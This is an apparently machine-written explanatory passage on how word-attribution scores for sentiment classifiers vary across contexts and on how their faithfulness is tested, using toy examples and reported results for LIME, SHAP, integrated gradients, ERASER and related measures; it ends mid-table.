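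One objection to the 0.5 is that adding "good" never raises the classifier's output by that amount. It raises the output by 2 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that an average over all such comparisons is a sensible summary, because people who ask for an explanation usually have one particular comparison in mind. They also give a more extreme case, a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Every input then gets the same Shapley value, the output divided by the number of inputs, even if one input is far larger than the rest. The "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues implies that the best number depends on which altered inputs matter to the user. For "not good", someone who wants to know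 what "good" does in this sentence should use −1. The 0.5 is the word's share under a fair division of the output, which few readers of a heatmap are looking for.

A score of zero is ambiguous for the same reason. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, describe a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. Integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero when both are off, and also when both are on and cancel each other out.

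### Negation and emphasis in trained classifiers

Trained sentiment classifiers also contain terms like the −3. Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, predicted "positive" with 98.2% confidence, and the pair "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction although "bad" is a negative word. A convolutional network, an older design that they trained from scratch, predicted "negative" with 97.6% confidence. It mostly picked up negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". DistilBERT also had higher accuracy on the validation set, 0.91 against 0.82. In this comparison, the effect of "bad" had to change in the classifier that handled the context better.

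Like negation, intensifiers and adverbs of degree can change a word's score. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) notes that they rescale the sentiment of the words they modify. In DistilBERT, "painfully" had a negative attribution but a large positive interaction with "funny" in "painfully funny". *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a long negative movie review in which the decisive phrase is "very little positive". Someone who saw only "positive" highlighted would be misled about the reason for the prediction.

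If pair terms cause the variation, one remedy is to report them separately. Bordt and von Luxburg extend Shapley values to groups of up to n words. With n = 2, "good" gets a score of 2 in both toy sentences, and the pair "not" and "good" gets −3 in the second. But a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs to report, and pairs may not be enough. A random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg examined on income data relied on interactions among many more than two features.

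Some interaction methods separate the terms less cleanly. Integrated Hessians (Janizek et al.) applies integrated gradients a second time, to the scores themselves, to find how much each word contributed to another word's score. For "not good", with a baseline of zero, it assigns 1.25 to "good" alone, −0.75 to "not" alone, and −0.75 to the pair in each of its two directions. The four numbers correctly add up to −1, but the score for "good" alone is still 1.25 in this sentence and 2 in the other.

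### Saturation

A word's score can also vary when the word changes the logit by the same amount every time. Suppose it always adds 2. If the rest of the sentence has a logit of 0, the word raises the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 0.38. If the rest has a logit of 3, the probability rises from 0.95 to 0.99, a gain of 0.04. This is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines as the flattening of the model's output around the input.

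How much the score shrinks depends on the method. The following scores are on the probability scale, calculated by treating the rest of the sentence as a single unit and using a baseline with a logit of 0.

| Method | Rest of the sentence has logit 0 | Rest of the sentence has logit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Shapley | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.01 |

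Shapley averages the word's gain of 0.38 when it is added first and 0.04 when it is added second. Integrated gradients divides the rise from 0.50 to 0.99 in proportion to the logits, so the word gets two fifths of it. On the logit scale, all four methods give the word a score of 2 in both sentences. Someone who finds that "great" matters less in enthusiastic reviews than in lukewarm ones should therefore recompute the scores with logits before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

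### Redundancy

Switching to logits doesn't help when the flattening occurs inside the network. Suppose a classifier's score is 1 if a review contains "great" or "superb" or both, and 0 otherwise. When only "great" occurs, deletion and Shapley both give it 1. When both words occur, deletion gives each of them 0, because removing either one leaves the score at 1. Shapley averages over the orders in which the words can be added. The first word added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. If the classifier treated five words this way and all five occurred, Shapley would give each 0.2, and deletion would still give each 0.

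Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) build the same situation from a few artificial neurons in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Their network computes y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂). When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves y at 1, and the gradient is also zero. Integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5, because y rises during the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then levels off.

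DistilBERT shows a milder form of redundancy. Janizek and colleagues found that negative adjectives describing the same noun interact positively, so each further adjective makes the others matter less. This seems reasonable for a sentiment classifier, since a reader who has already seen "dull" and "lifeless" learns little from "tedious". A word's score therefore depends on how many other words express the same opinion.

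### Constant scores require an additive classifier

Suppose that every word w has a fixed number c_w, and that deleting w lowers the classifier's score by c_w in every text that contains it. Then the score of a text with the words w₁, …, wₙ is

F(w₁ … wₙ) = b + c_w₁ + … + c_wₙ,

where b is the score of the empty text.

To prove this, we delete the last word, which by assumption lowers the score by c_wₙ, so F(w₁ … wₙ) = F(w₁ … wₙ₋₁) + c_wₙ. The assumption also covers the remaining text, so deleting its last word lowers the score by c_wₙ₋₁. After n deletions only the empty text is left, with score b, and adding up the n steps gives the formula. Conversely, in any classifier of this form, deleting w always lowers the score by c_w.

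Completeness already implies this for integrated gradients and SHAP. Deletion needs a separate proof because its scores don't have to add up to the output. In "not good", the deletion scores are −1 and −3, which add up to −4, while the output is −1.

Constant word scores are a property of additive classifiers, which add up fixed word weights and ignore everything else. Such a classifier gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same total score because they contain the same words. If a classifier treats the two differently, the effect of deleting some word must depend on the text, and a method that reported the same effect everywhere would be wrong about at least one text. A faithful method can therefore give a word different scores in different contexts, and it must do so for some words if the classifier handles negation.

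The proof uses deletions from fragments as well as from natural sentences. If a collection of reviews never contains "not", the toy classifier always gives "good" a score of 2 there, even though the classifier isn't additive. A stable score in one dataset therefore doesn't show that the classifier would behave additively in another.

Small departures also add up. If the effect of each deletion stays within 0.1 of a fixed weight, the same steps guarantee only that the score of a 20-word text is within 2 of the sum of its weights. On the logit scale, a difference of 2 separates a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.88.

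Logistic regression on word counts is additive in its logit. With TF-IDF vectors scaled to length 1 it is not, because each added word shrinks the entries of the others. Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, may be unable to behave additively. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* for a simplified transformer without information about word positions. Its attention layers combine words by a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. If a text consists of one word repeated, the average and the output are the same for one copy as for ten, whereas an additive classifier would add the word's weight ten times for ten copies.

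Real transformers receive position information, and BERT also puts a special token in front of the text, whose share of the attention shrinks as words are added. The proof doesn't cover these cases directly, so the evidence for them comes largely from experiments. Leemann and colleagues generated texts of about 15 words from a ten-word vocabulary, with labels drawn according to a sum of fixed word weights. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts and tested them on repetitions of the word "perfect". The sum rises with each repetition, but the transformers' outputs stayed nearly constant, whereas simple fully connected networks learned the relation well. This is good evidence about what training produces, though one repeated word is very different from ordinary text.

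Averaging can make a word's score vary with context for reasons unrelated to meaning. Suppose "good" has the value 2, every other word has the value 0, and the output is their plain average. Deleting "good" then lowers the output by 1 in a two-word text and by 0.5 in a four-word text. Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model, SLALOM, that describes each word by two numbers, a value and an importance that sets its weight in the average. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the classifier's new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next best method. A word's two numbers can stay fixed while its influence falls as the text gets longer. But an average always lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it. If "good" alone gives 2 and "not" alone gives 0, SLALOM cannot give "not good" −1, so it accounts for the effect of text length better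 than for negation.

### Variation that comes from the method

A word's score can also change because of how the method produces it, even when the classifier treats the word the same way. The simplest case is rescaling. Suppose an additive classifier gives "good" a weight of 2, "masterpiece" a weight of 4 and every other word 0, and a program divides each sentence's scores by the largest one before coloring the words. "Good" then gets 1 in "good film" and 0.5 in a sentence that also contains "masterpiece", although its raw score is 2 in both. Dividing by the sum of the scores instead gives 1 and 0.33.

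Methods that fit a surrogate to shortened copies of a text work less well when the text is short. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) point out in *XPROAX* that the length of the text limits the number of possible copies, so a very short text leaves the surrogate with too few samples. "Not good" has only four: the full text, "not", "good" and the empty text. Drawing 5,000 copies merely repeats these four, so one odd output has a large effect. If the classifier output 1 instead of 0 for the empty text, the average output without "good" would rise to 0.5, and the word's score in the unweighted fit would fall from 0.5 to 0.

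LIME's usual sampling makes this worse because it removes at least one word from each copy. Unless the program adds the unaltered text separately, the surrogate for "not good" is never fitted to an example with both words. A linear fit to the other three copies, with no penalty on large coefficients, gives "good" 2 and "not" 0, so the explanation misses the negation. Long texts are also a problem, because any sample covers only a tiny fraction of the possible copies.

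The altered copies may also be unlike any text the classifier was trained on. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that labels every natural text correctly but predicts the opposite sentiment if the text has no verb. In "The food was nice", deleting "was" changes the prediction from positive to negative, so "was" gets a strongly positive score. In "The food was awful", the same deletion changes the prediction from negative to positive, so "was" gets a strongly negative score. Both scores correctly describe how the classifier handles the verbless fragments, but they don't explain how it classifies natural reviews.

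To measure how far such deletions move BERT's representation of a text, Rychener and colleagues removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words from each of 10,000 Wikipedia snippets. The distance between the original and altered representations, measured over the whole collection, was 8.6 for words and 4.1 for sentences. Scattered deletions therefore produce stranger inputs, but the distances don't establish that a classifier's predictions on those inputs are wrong. Rychener and colleagues recommend scoring whole sentences, though they allow that single words may suit short texts such as tweets, but a sentence's score doesn't isolate the effect of any one word.

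Another remedy is to replace a hidden word with words that plausibly fit the gap. This keeps the text natural but makes the score depend on context in a new way. In "a great film, I loved every minute", most plausible replacements for "great" are also positive, so replacing it changes the classifier's output little and its score is low. In "a great film", the replacements vary more, so the score can be higher. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values face this dilemma in general. Ignoring the relations between inputs forces the model to extrapolate to unfamiliar cases, while respecting them requires a second model of those relations and can give credit to inputs that the classifier never uses.

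### Telling the causes apart

An additive classifier can be used to check any attribution method. Its true word weights don't vary between sentences, so if a method's scores for a word do, the method or its settings must be responsible. Han and colleagues' guiding principle for choosing a method is similar. If the classifier is linear, the explanation should recover it exactly. Lopardo and Garreau ran a related test with logistic models on TF-IDF vectors, where a word's true contribution is its coefficient times its TF-IDF entry in that text. LIME was good at finding the most important words, but the words Anchors selected had an average overlap with them of only 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB.

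*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* (2023) tested explainers on models with known feature contributions, including some models with feature interactions. Every explainer's errors grew with the number of features and with the number and order of interactions. SHAP's scores were closest to the known contributions, often by several orders of magnitude. Explaining an additive classifier correctly is therefore a minimum requirement, and a method that does so may still explain BERT badly.

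The checks below apply to a word whose score differs between two sentences. F(A, B) is the logit with words A and B both present, F(A) is the logit with B deleted, F(B) is the logit with A deleted, and F(neither) is the logit with both deleted.

| Cause | Model or method? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, emphasis and other interactions | Model | Compute F(A, B) − F(A) − F(B) + F(neither). It is 0 if the two words act separately and −3 for "not good". |
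| Saturation of the probability | Output scale, which the user chooses | Score the logit instead. The variation from this cause disappears. |
| Redundancy | Model | Delete both words together. The output falls by more than the two separate deletions suggest. |
| Dilution in longer texts | Model | Add neutral words to the shorter text. The word's raw score shrinks. |
| Rescaling within a sentence | Method | Compare the raw scores. |
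| Too few copies of a short text | Method | List every possible copy, leave out one at a time and fit the surrogate again. Large jumps show that single copies decide the score. |
| Altered texts unlike the training data | Both: the method supplies the fragments, and the model reacts to them | Hide the word in several ways, such as deletion, a mask token and plausible replacements. A score that changes greatly depends on how the word was hidden. |

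## How can one tell whether a word's score reflects the model?

When a word's score differs between two reviews, the difference may come from the classifier or from the attribution method. To find out which, one needs evidence about the classifier that is independent of the attribution method.

A word's score can look sensible without reflecting how the model works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness to the classifier's reasoning from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this heatmap because they could recognize errors from the highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier works. Jacovi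 and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment. The tests should not involve the correct labels either, because a method ought to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

In practice too, explanations that people find more plausible can be less faithful to the model. For *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022) had ten data scientists mark the words that supported the sentiment label in 1,973 sentences from movie reviews. The words selected by Anchors matched these marks better than those selected by LIME or SHAP. But when BERT received only the selected words, it labeled 67% of the sentences correctly with Anchors, 88% with SHAP and 93% with LIME. LIME came first on this test for all eight classifiers. However, the test breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule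 about correct labels. If a classifier mislabels a sentence, the words from a faithful explanation should lead it to repeat the mistake, but this test would count that as a failure.

### Removing the top-scored words

If a prediction depends on a word, the classifier should become less confident without it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets for testing explanations, use this idea in two measures. Let p(x) be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the text x, and let r be the top-scored words. Then

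comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depends on the selected words, and low sufficiency means that those words alone are enough to produce it.

Both values depend on how many words count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues therefore average over several cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and call the result the area over the perturbation curve:

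AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σₖ [p(x) − p(x without rₖ)], with k running from 0 to |B|.

Here |B| is the number of cut-offs, rₖ contains the words up to the k-th cut-off, and r₀ is empty. Sufficiency uses the same formula with p(rₖ alone) in place of p(x without rₖ).

In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "The plot drags but the cast is superb and funny" positive with a probability of 0.90. An attribution method ranks "superb" first, followed by "funny", "cast", "but" and "and". The table omits the 1% and 5% cut-offs because they amount to less than one word in a ten-word review.

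| Top words | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| superb | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| superb, funny | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.97 | −0.07 |
| all five | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.96 | −0.06 |

The average comprehensiveness is 1.55/4 = 0.39, and the average sufficiency is 0.22/4 = 0.055. Sufficiency is negative in three rows because the classifier is more confident when it receives only the praise than when it also receives the complaint about the plot.

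DeYoung and colleagues applied the measures to a BERT-based classifier of long movie reviews. They also scored how well each ranking of the words agreed with passages that people had marked as evidence. Higher scores mean closer agreement.

| Ranking from | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
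| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both removal measures, although its scores agreed with people's judgements barely more than random scores did. Removing random words (last row) already lowers the probability by 0.058, so only a drop beyond that counts in a method's favour.

Both measures use only the ranking of the words by score. An explanation that gives "superb" 0.9 and "funny" 0.1 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. A good result therefore can't confirm the size of a word's score, which is what the standard deviation σ_w describes. It also doesn't show where the ranking came from. A sentiment dictionary compiled without consulting the classifier would probably still beat random scores on most reviews, because trained classifiers respond to words like "superb".

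### Texts unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that a review with words missing is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability falls, the missing word may have been important, or the gap itself may have caused the drop.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* argues that this version of the objection is imprecise. For a particular trained classifier, removing the words clearly caused the fall. But the classifier never learned from data how to treat masked text, so its output on such text depends on the random seed and lingering effects of earlier training, which people don't expect a word's score to describe.

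The paper's example is a BERT classifier that labels single words from a sentiment dictionary. The method scores a word by replacing it with a mask token, so every score depends on the classifier's output for a lone mask, an input that never occurred in training. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive and "dreadful" 0.02. If a lone mask happens to get 0.9, "superb" scores 0.08 and "dreadful" scores −0.88. If the mask gets 0.1 in another training run, the scores are 0.88 and −0.08. The predictions for both words are the same in the two runs, but a different word looks important in each.

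The method used to hide words affects a classifier's accuracy. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem* hid the same random words in several ways and measured the classifiers' accuracy. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. Both methods removed the same information, so the gap must come from how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the classifier.

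### Training on masked text

One reply is to train the classifier again after each removal, so that masked texts are no longer strange to it. This procedure, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", comes from image recognition. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

1. Score the words of every text and mask the top 10%.
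2. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and record its performance.
3. Score the remaining words with the new classifier, mask another 10%, and repeat until only masks are left.

Step 3 computes new scores to account for redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", which still reveals the sentiment. A faithful method may give "liked" a low score at first, but it should give it a high one once "great" is masked.

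If the method is faithful, removing the words it scores highest should reduce the model's performance faster than removing random words. Madsen and colleagues report the area between the two performance curves as a percentage of the largest area possible, where zero means the method does no better than random.

| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, RoBERTa | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
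| Gradient norm | 7.6 | 26.1 | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| Gradient × input | 28.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 35.1 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that an attribution method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. Integrated gradients came first on both sentiment datasets, but on one synthetic question-answering task it scored −27.9 with RoBERTa, which is clearly worse than random. The gradient norm was nearly useless for the LSTM on IMDB but respectable for RoBERTa.

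Retraining has two drawbacks. First, the results describe a series of new classifiers rather than the one being explained. Second, masking can leak the label. If the method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, the new classifier can learn that any remaining "bad" signals a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but cannot make it look more faithful.

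*The Out-of-Distribution Problem* instead trains a single classifier to handle missing words. For each training text, the procedure adds a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. When random words were removed from the input, these classifiers were up to 23 points more accurate than ordinary ones. On complete SST-2 sentences, they were only half a point less accurate, according to the paper's supplement.

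The explanations' scores mostly got worse. On SST-2, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 46 points, and its sufficiency rose from 2 to 6. This suggests that an ordinary classifier's probability falls partly because the text is strange, which makes the method look better than it is. But on SNLI, where the classifier decides how two sentences relate logically, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients improved from 34 to 43.

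The SST-2 test used sentences short enough for a program to try every possible set of words and find the best result any explanation could achieve. For the classifiers trained on masked copies, the highest possible comprehensiveness was 49 points, so LIME's 46 is close to the maximum, though it could easily look mediocre to a reader who assumed the maximum was 100.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, mask anything from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch. They then test statistically whether the classifier's internal representations of masked test texts resemble those of randomly masked validation texts. This test can detect unusual inputs but can't prove that there are none. They evaluated nine attribution methods with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. After this training, methods that score words by masking them became consistently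 more faithful and generally outperformed the gradient methods.

Methods that mask words have an advantage in that ranking, because the test also masks words. One of the nine methods searches directly for the masking order that gives the best test result, so its result is not independent evidence, although its explanations may well be useful. Both remedies change how the classifier is trained, so neither can validate word scores from an ordinary classifier that is already in use.

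### Soft masking

Zhao and Shan proposed soft masking in 2024 as another reply to the objection, and it also takes the size of each score into account. As *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* describes it, each word needs a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. A program keeps each word's embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero, then measures the distance between the model's output probabilities for the altered text and the original.

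Let D_keep be this distance when the program keeps words according to their scores, D_drop the distance when it removes them according to their scores, and D₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep)/D₀,

soft comprehensiveness = D_drop/D₀.

Higher values are better for both measures. But a method can improve its soft sufficiency by giving every word a higher score, since the program then keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the program kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients. Soft sufficiency was also higher for random scores, at 0.132 compared with 0.089.

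The 2026 paper removes this advantage by raising all the scores in a text to a power α, set so that the average of the new scores equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three words on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6. The words' ranking by score stays the same, and two methods with the same π keep the same expected share of the text. The paper repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

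With this correction, random scores came last on soft sufficiency on SST-2, as they should. On soft comprehensiveness, however, random scores for Llama got 0.312 and beat seven of the eight attribution methods. The exception was Grad-ELLM, which the same paper introduces and which scored 0.315. For Mistral 7B, random scores beat all eight. The paper leaves open whether the methods rank words badly or the models need more context than the altered texts provide.

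Soft masking may be part of the problem. In this version, each altered copy still mixes intact embeddings with zeros, and zeros were a poor way of hiding words from BERT. Averaging over 15 such copies doesn't make any one of them more like a real review. So the correction makes the comparison between methods fairer but doesn't answer the original objection.

### Robust classifiers get low removal scores

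Removal scores also depend on how easily missing words change the classifier's prediction, whatever the quality of the explanation. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) shows this with the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", to which the classifier gives a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking the three words that integrated gradients ranks highest, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowers this to 71.7%. Masking "The" and "and" as well raises it to 94.8%, and the single word "words" gets 94.6%.

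Crothers and colleagues mask words in order of importance until the predicted class changes. Their score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens masked by that point. The predicted class never changes for the phrase above, so it gets the lowest possible score, although masking its top three words lowered the probability considerably.

They compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, using integrated gradients for both. Each cell gives BERT first.

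| Dataset | Performance (F1) | Removal score | Texts whose class never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35% / 36% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9% / 86% |
| Toxic news-site comments | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88% / 94% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 6% / 14% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers perform equally well, but BERT's removal score is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment will rarely make it toxic, so a classifier that still predicts "harmless" after the deletions is arguably correct. Earlier work took RoBERTa's low scores as a sign that it was less interpretable than BERT, but the scores don't support that conclusion.

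Crothers and colleagues accept removal scores for comparing explanations of one classifier, but not for comparing classifiers. The same objection applies to comparing scores between sentences, because a review that praises a film in five different ways will keep its label through more removals than a review with one decisive adjective. Subtracting the score for removing random words from the same sentence helps, but the comparison still depends on how reliably the classifier handles masked text.

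### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building cases in which they know the right explanation in advance. A protocol by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues does this by planting artificial shortcuts in a real dataset. For example, one might insert a meaningless word into many training reviews and label all of those reviews positive. A classifier trained on them should learn to rely on the word, and a faithful method should then rank it at the top. Madsen, Meade and colleagues regard this protocol as the most valid alternative to their own test. Bastings and colleagues found that the results depended on the model and the task.

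This test is limited because it covers only the planted word. Madsen and colleagues point out that a classifier may behave very differently on texts with a shortcut than on texts without one. A word that always means "positive" is also about the easiest thing to explain, so a method that finds it may still handle "not good" badly.

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) instead joins ordinary sentences from different classes into one text, called a mosaic. When an attribution method explains the class "positive", words with positive scores should lie in the positive sentences and words with negative scores in the others. *TextFocus* measures the share of the total score that falls in the correct sentences, after dividing each sentence's scores by its length.

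Suppose a mosaic contains one positive and one negative sentence. Per word, the positive sentence has 0.30 in positive scores and 0.05 in negative ones, while the negative sentence has 0.05 in positive scores and 0.20 in negative ones. The share of the total that matches the sign of its sentence is (0.30 + 0.20)/(0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 0.83. Random scores would give a share of about 0.5, as did integrated gradients on a network with random weights.

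| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The classifiers here were versions of DistilBERT. (DeepLIFT compares the activity of each artificial neuron with its activity for a baseline, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the text.)

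The two studies computed the gradient score differently, which can explain why its result here seems to contradict the retraining test, where it clearly beat random scores for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues used the norm of the gradient, which has no sign. Mariotti and colleagues averaged the slopes over the embedding's dimensions, and the sign of that average carries no useful information about the word. A measure that depends on signs will therefore return a value near chance, even if the sizes of the gradients are informative.

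Mosaics can count a correct negative score as an error, because a positive review may contain criticism. To reduce such cases, Mariotti and colleagues use only sentences that the classifier labels correctly. A mosaic of four sentences with separators between them is also an unusual input for a classifier of single sentences. To check whether position matters, they repeated one sentence several times within a mosaic. The ranking of its words stayed similar from copy to copy, with an average similarity of about 0.9 out of 1.

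A more important limitation for single words is that the test works only at the level of sentences. A method could spread a positive sentence's score evenly over "a", "superb" and "film", do the same for negative sentences, and still get a perfect 1. A high result rules out gross errors but doesn't show that the score for "superb" is correct.

### Same explanation, same prediction

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose a formal requirement that involves no removal at all. Two inputs with the same explanation should get the same prediction. If f(x) is the predicted class and e(x) the explanation, the consistency at x is

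m(x) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x)],

where x′ is a random input from the same data. The consistency of the method as a whole is the average of m(x) over all inputs.

To estimate this measure from a sample, one takes each text and finds what share of the other texts with the same explanation get the same label from the classifier. A text whose explanation matches no other counts as zero. Suppose each explanation is a single highlighted word, and five reviews have "great" highlighted. The classifier labels four of them positive and one negative. Each positive review has the same label as three of the other four, which gives 0.75, and the negative review has the same label as none, which gives 0. The estimate for these five reviews is (4 × 0.75 + 0)/5 = 0.6.

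Dasgupta and colleagues estimated the consistency of several explanation methods on a linear classifier of movie reviews. Highlighting the word with the largest weight, whatever its sign, scored 0.69. Anchors scored 0.54, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37. Highlighting every word has a true consistency of 1, but it scored 0 because no two reviews in the sample had the same explanation. They prove that no finite sample can verify the consistency of a method whose explanations never repeat.

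This is a serious limitation for word scores, which are real numbers attached to different words in every text. Even on data tables with fixed columns, the estimated consistency of exact SHAP values was at most 0.03 on six datasets. Coarse rounding raised it to 0.95 on one of them but left it at 0 on another.

In theory, SHAP is perfectly consistent, because completeness means that identical scores imply identical outputs. LIME has no such guarantee. SHAP's guarantee requires a constant baseline output. For text, if the baseline is a row of masks as long as the input, its output may change with the input's length.

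A method can also be perfectly consistent without identifying which words were responsible for a prediction. Suppose a method assigns the classifier's entire output to the first word and zero to every other word. Two texts with the same scores must then get the same prediction, so the method is perfectly consistent, but its scores show only what the classifier predicted.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a requirement that goes the other way, from inputs to explanations. If two similar inputs get similar predictions, their explanations should also be similar. They present this as an assumption behind much existing work, without endorsing it, and say it is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it. Neither requirement implies the other. A method that gives every input the same explanation always satisfies theirs, but its consistency is only the chance that two random inputs get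 the same prediction. That chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if the classifier predicts two classes equally often and 0.82 if the split is 90 to 10, so even this useless method can look fairly consistent on unbalanced data.

### Stable but unfaithful, faithful but unstable

A sentiment dictionary that gives "good" a score of 0.5 in every text is a more tempting constant explanation, because most readers would find it plausible. The score's standard deviation across sentences is zero, and no rerun or retraining can change it. In the toy classifier from earlier, F = 2·good − 3·not·good, the deletion score of "good" is 2 in "good film" and −1 in "not good", so the dictionary is wrong by 1.5 in both sentences as a measure of what deletion does. The deletion scores are exactly right by that measure, although their standard deviation is 1.5, three times their mean.

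Faithful scores can also change when the text barely changes. Suppose a classifier uses only the first word of a review and returns that word's sentiment. It labels both "Great film, superb cast" and "Superb film, great cast" positive. A faithful explanation must give all the credit to "great" in the first review and to "superb" in the second. This explanation would fail a test of rewording stability, because the two reviews mean the same and get the same prediction. A method that split the credit evenly between the two adjectives would pass, but it would hide the fact that the classifier uses only the first word. Yin and colleagues therefore measure both removal scores and stability.

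## How much do a word's scores vary across sentences in sentiment classifiers?

### The template test

A direct way to measure context variation is to put the same word into several sentences and change little else. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, did this with five templates. For the adjective "delicious" and the noun "soup", the templates give these texts:

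1. delicious soup
2. very delicious soup
3. the soup is delicious
4. a very delicious soup
5. this is a very delicious soup

Pairing each of twenty adjectives, ten positive and ten negative (such as "bland" and "awful"), with each of ten nouns gives 200 adjective-noun pairs, which make 1,000 texts. The classifier is an eight-layer network with an LSTM layer in the middle, and it correctly labels 95% of the Yelp reviews in its test set.

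The classifier's probability hardly changes within a set of five texts, with an average standard deviation of 0.005. The scores vary much more. The table gives averages over the 200 sets, ignoring the sign of the scores when taking means.

| Method | Adjective: mean | Adjective: deviation | Deviation / mean | Noun: mean | Noun: deviation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.441 | 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.819 |
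| ABELE | 0.139 | 0.062 | 0.45 | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.863 |
| XPROA | 0.441 | 0.148 | 0.34 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.776 |
| XPROB | 0.551 | 0.082 | 0.15 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.888 |

All four methods fit a linear surrogate, but they alter the text differently. LIME deletes words. ABELE and XPROA use a neural text generator to write similar texts. XPROB inserts words from the text into real reviews that the classifier assigns to the opposite class. XPROA and XPROB are Cai and colleagues' own methods.

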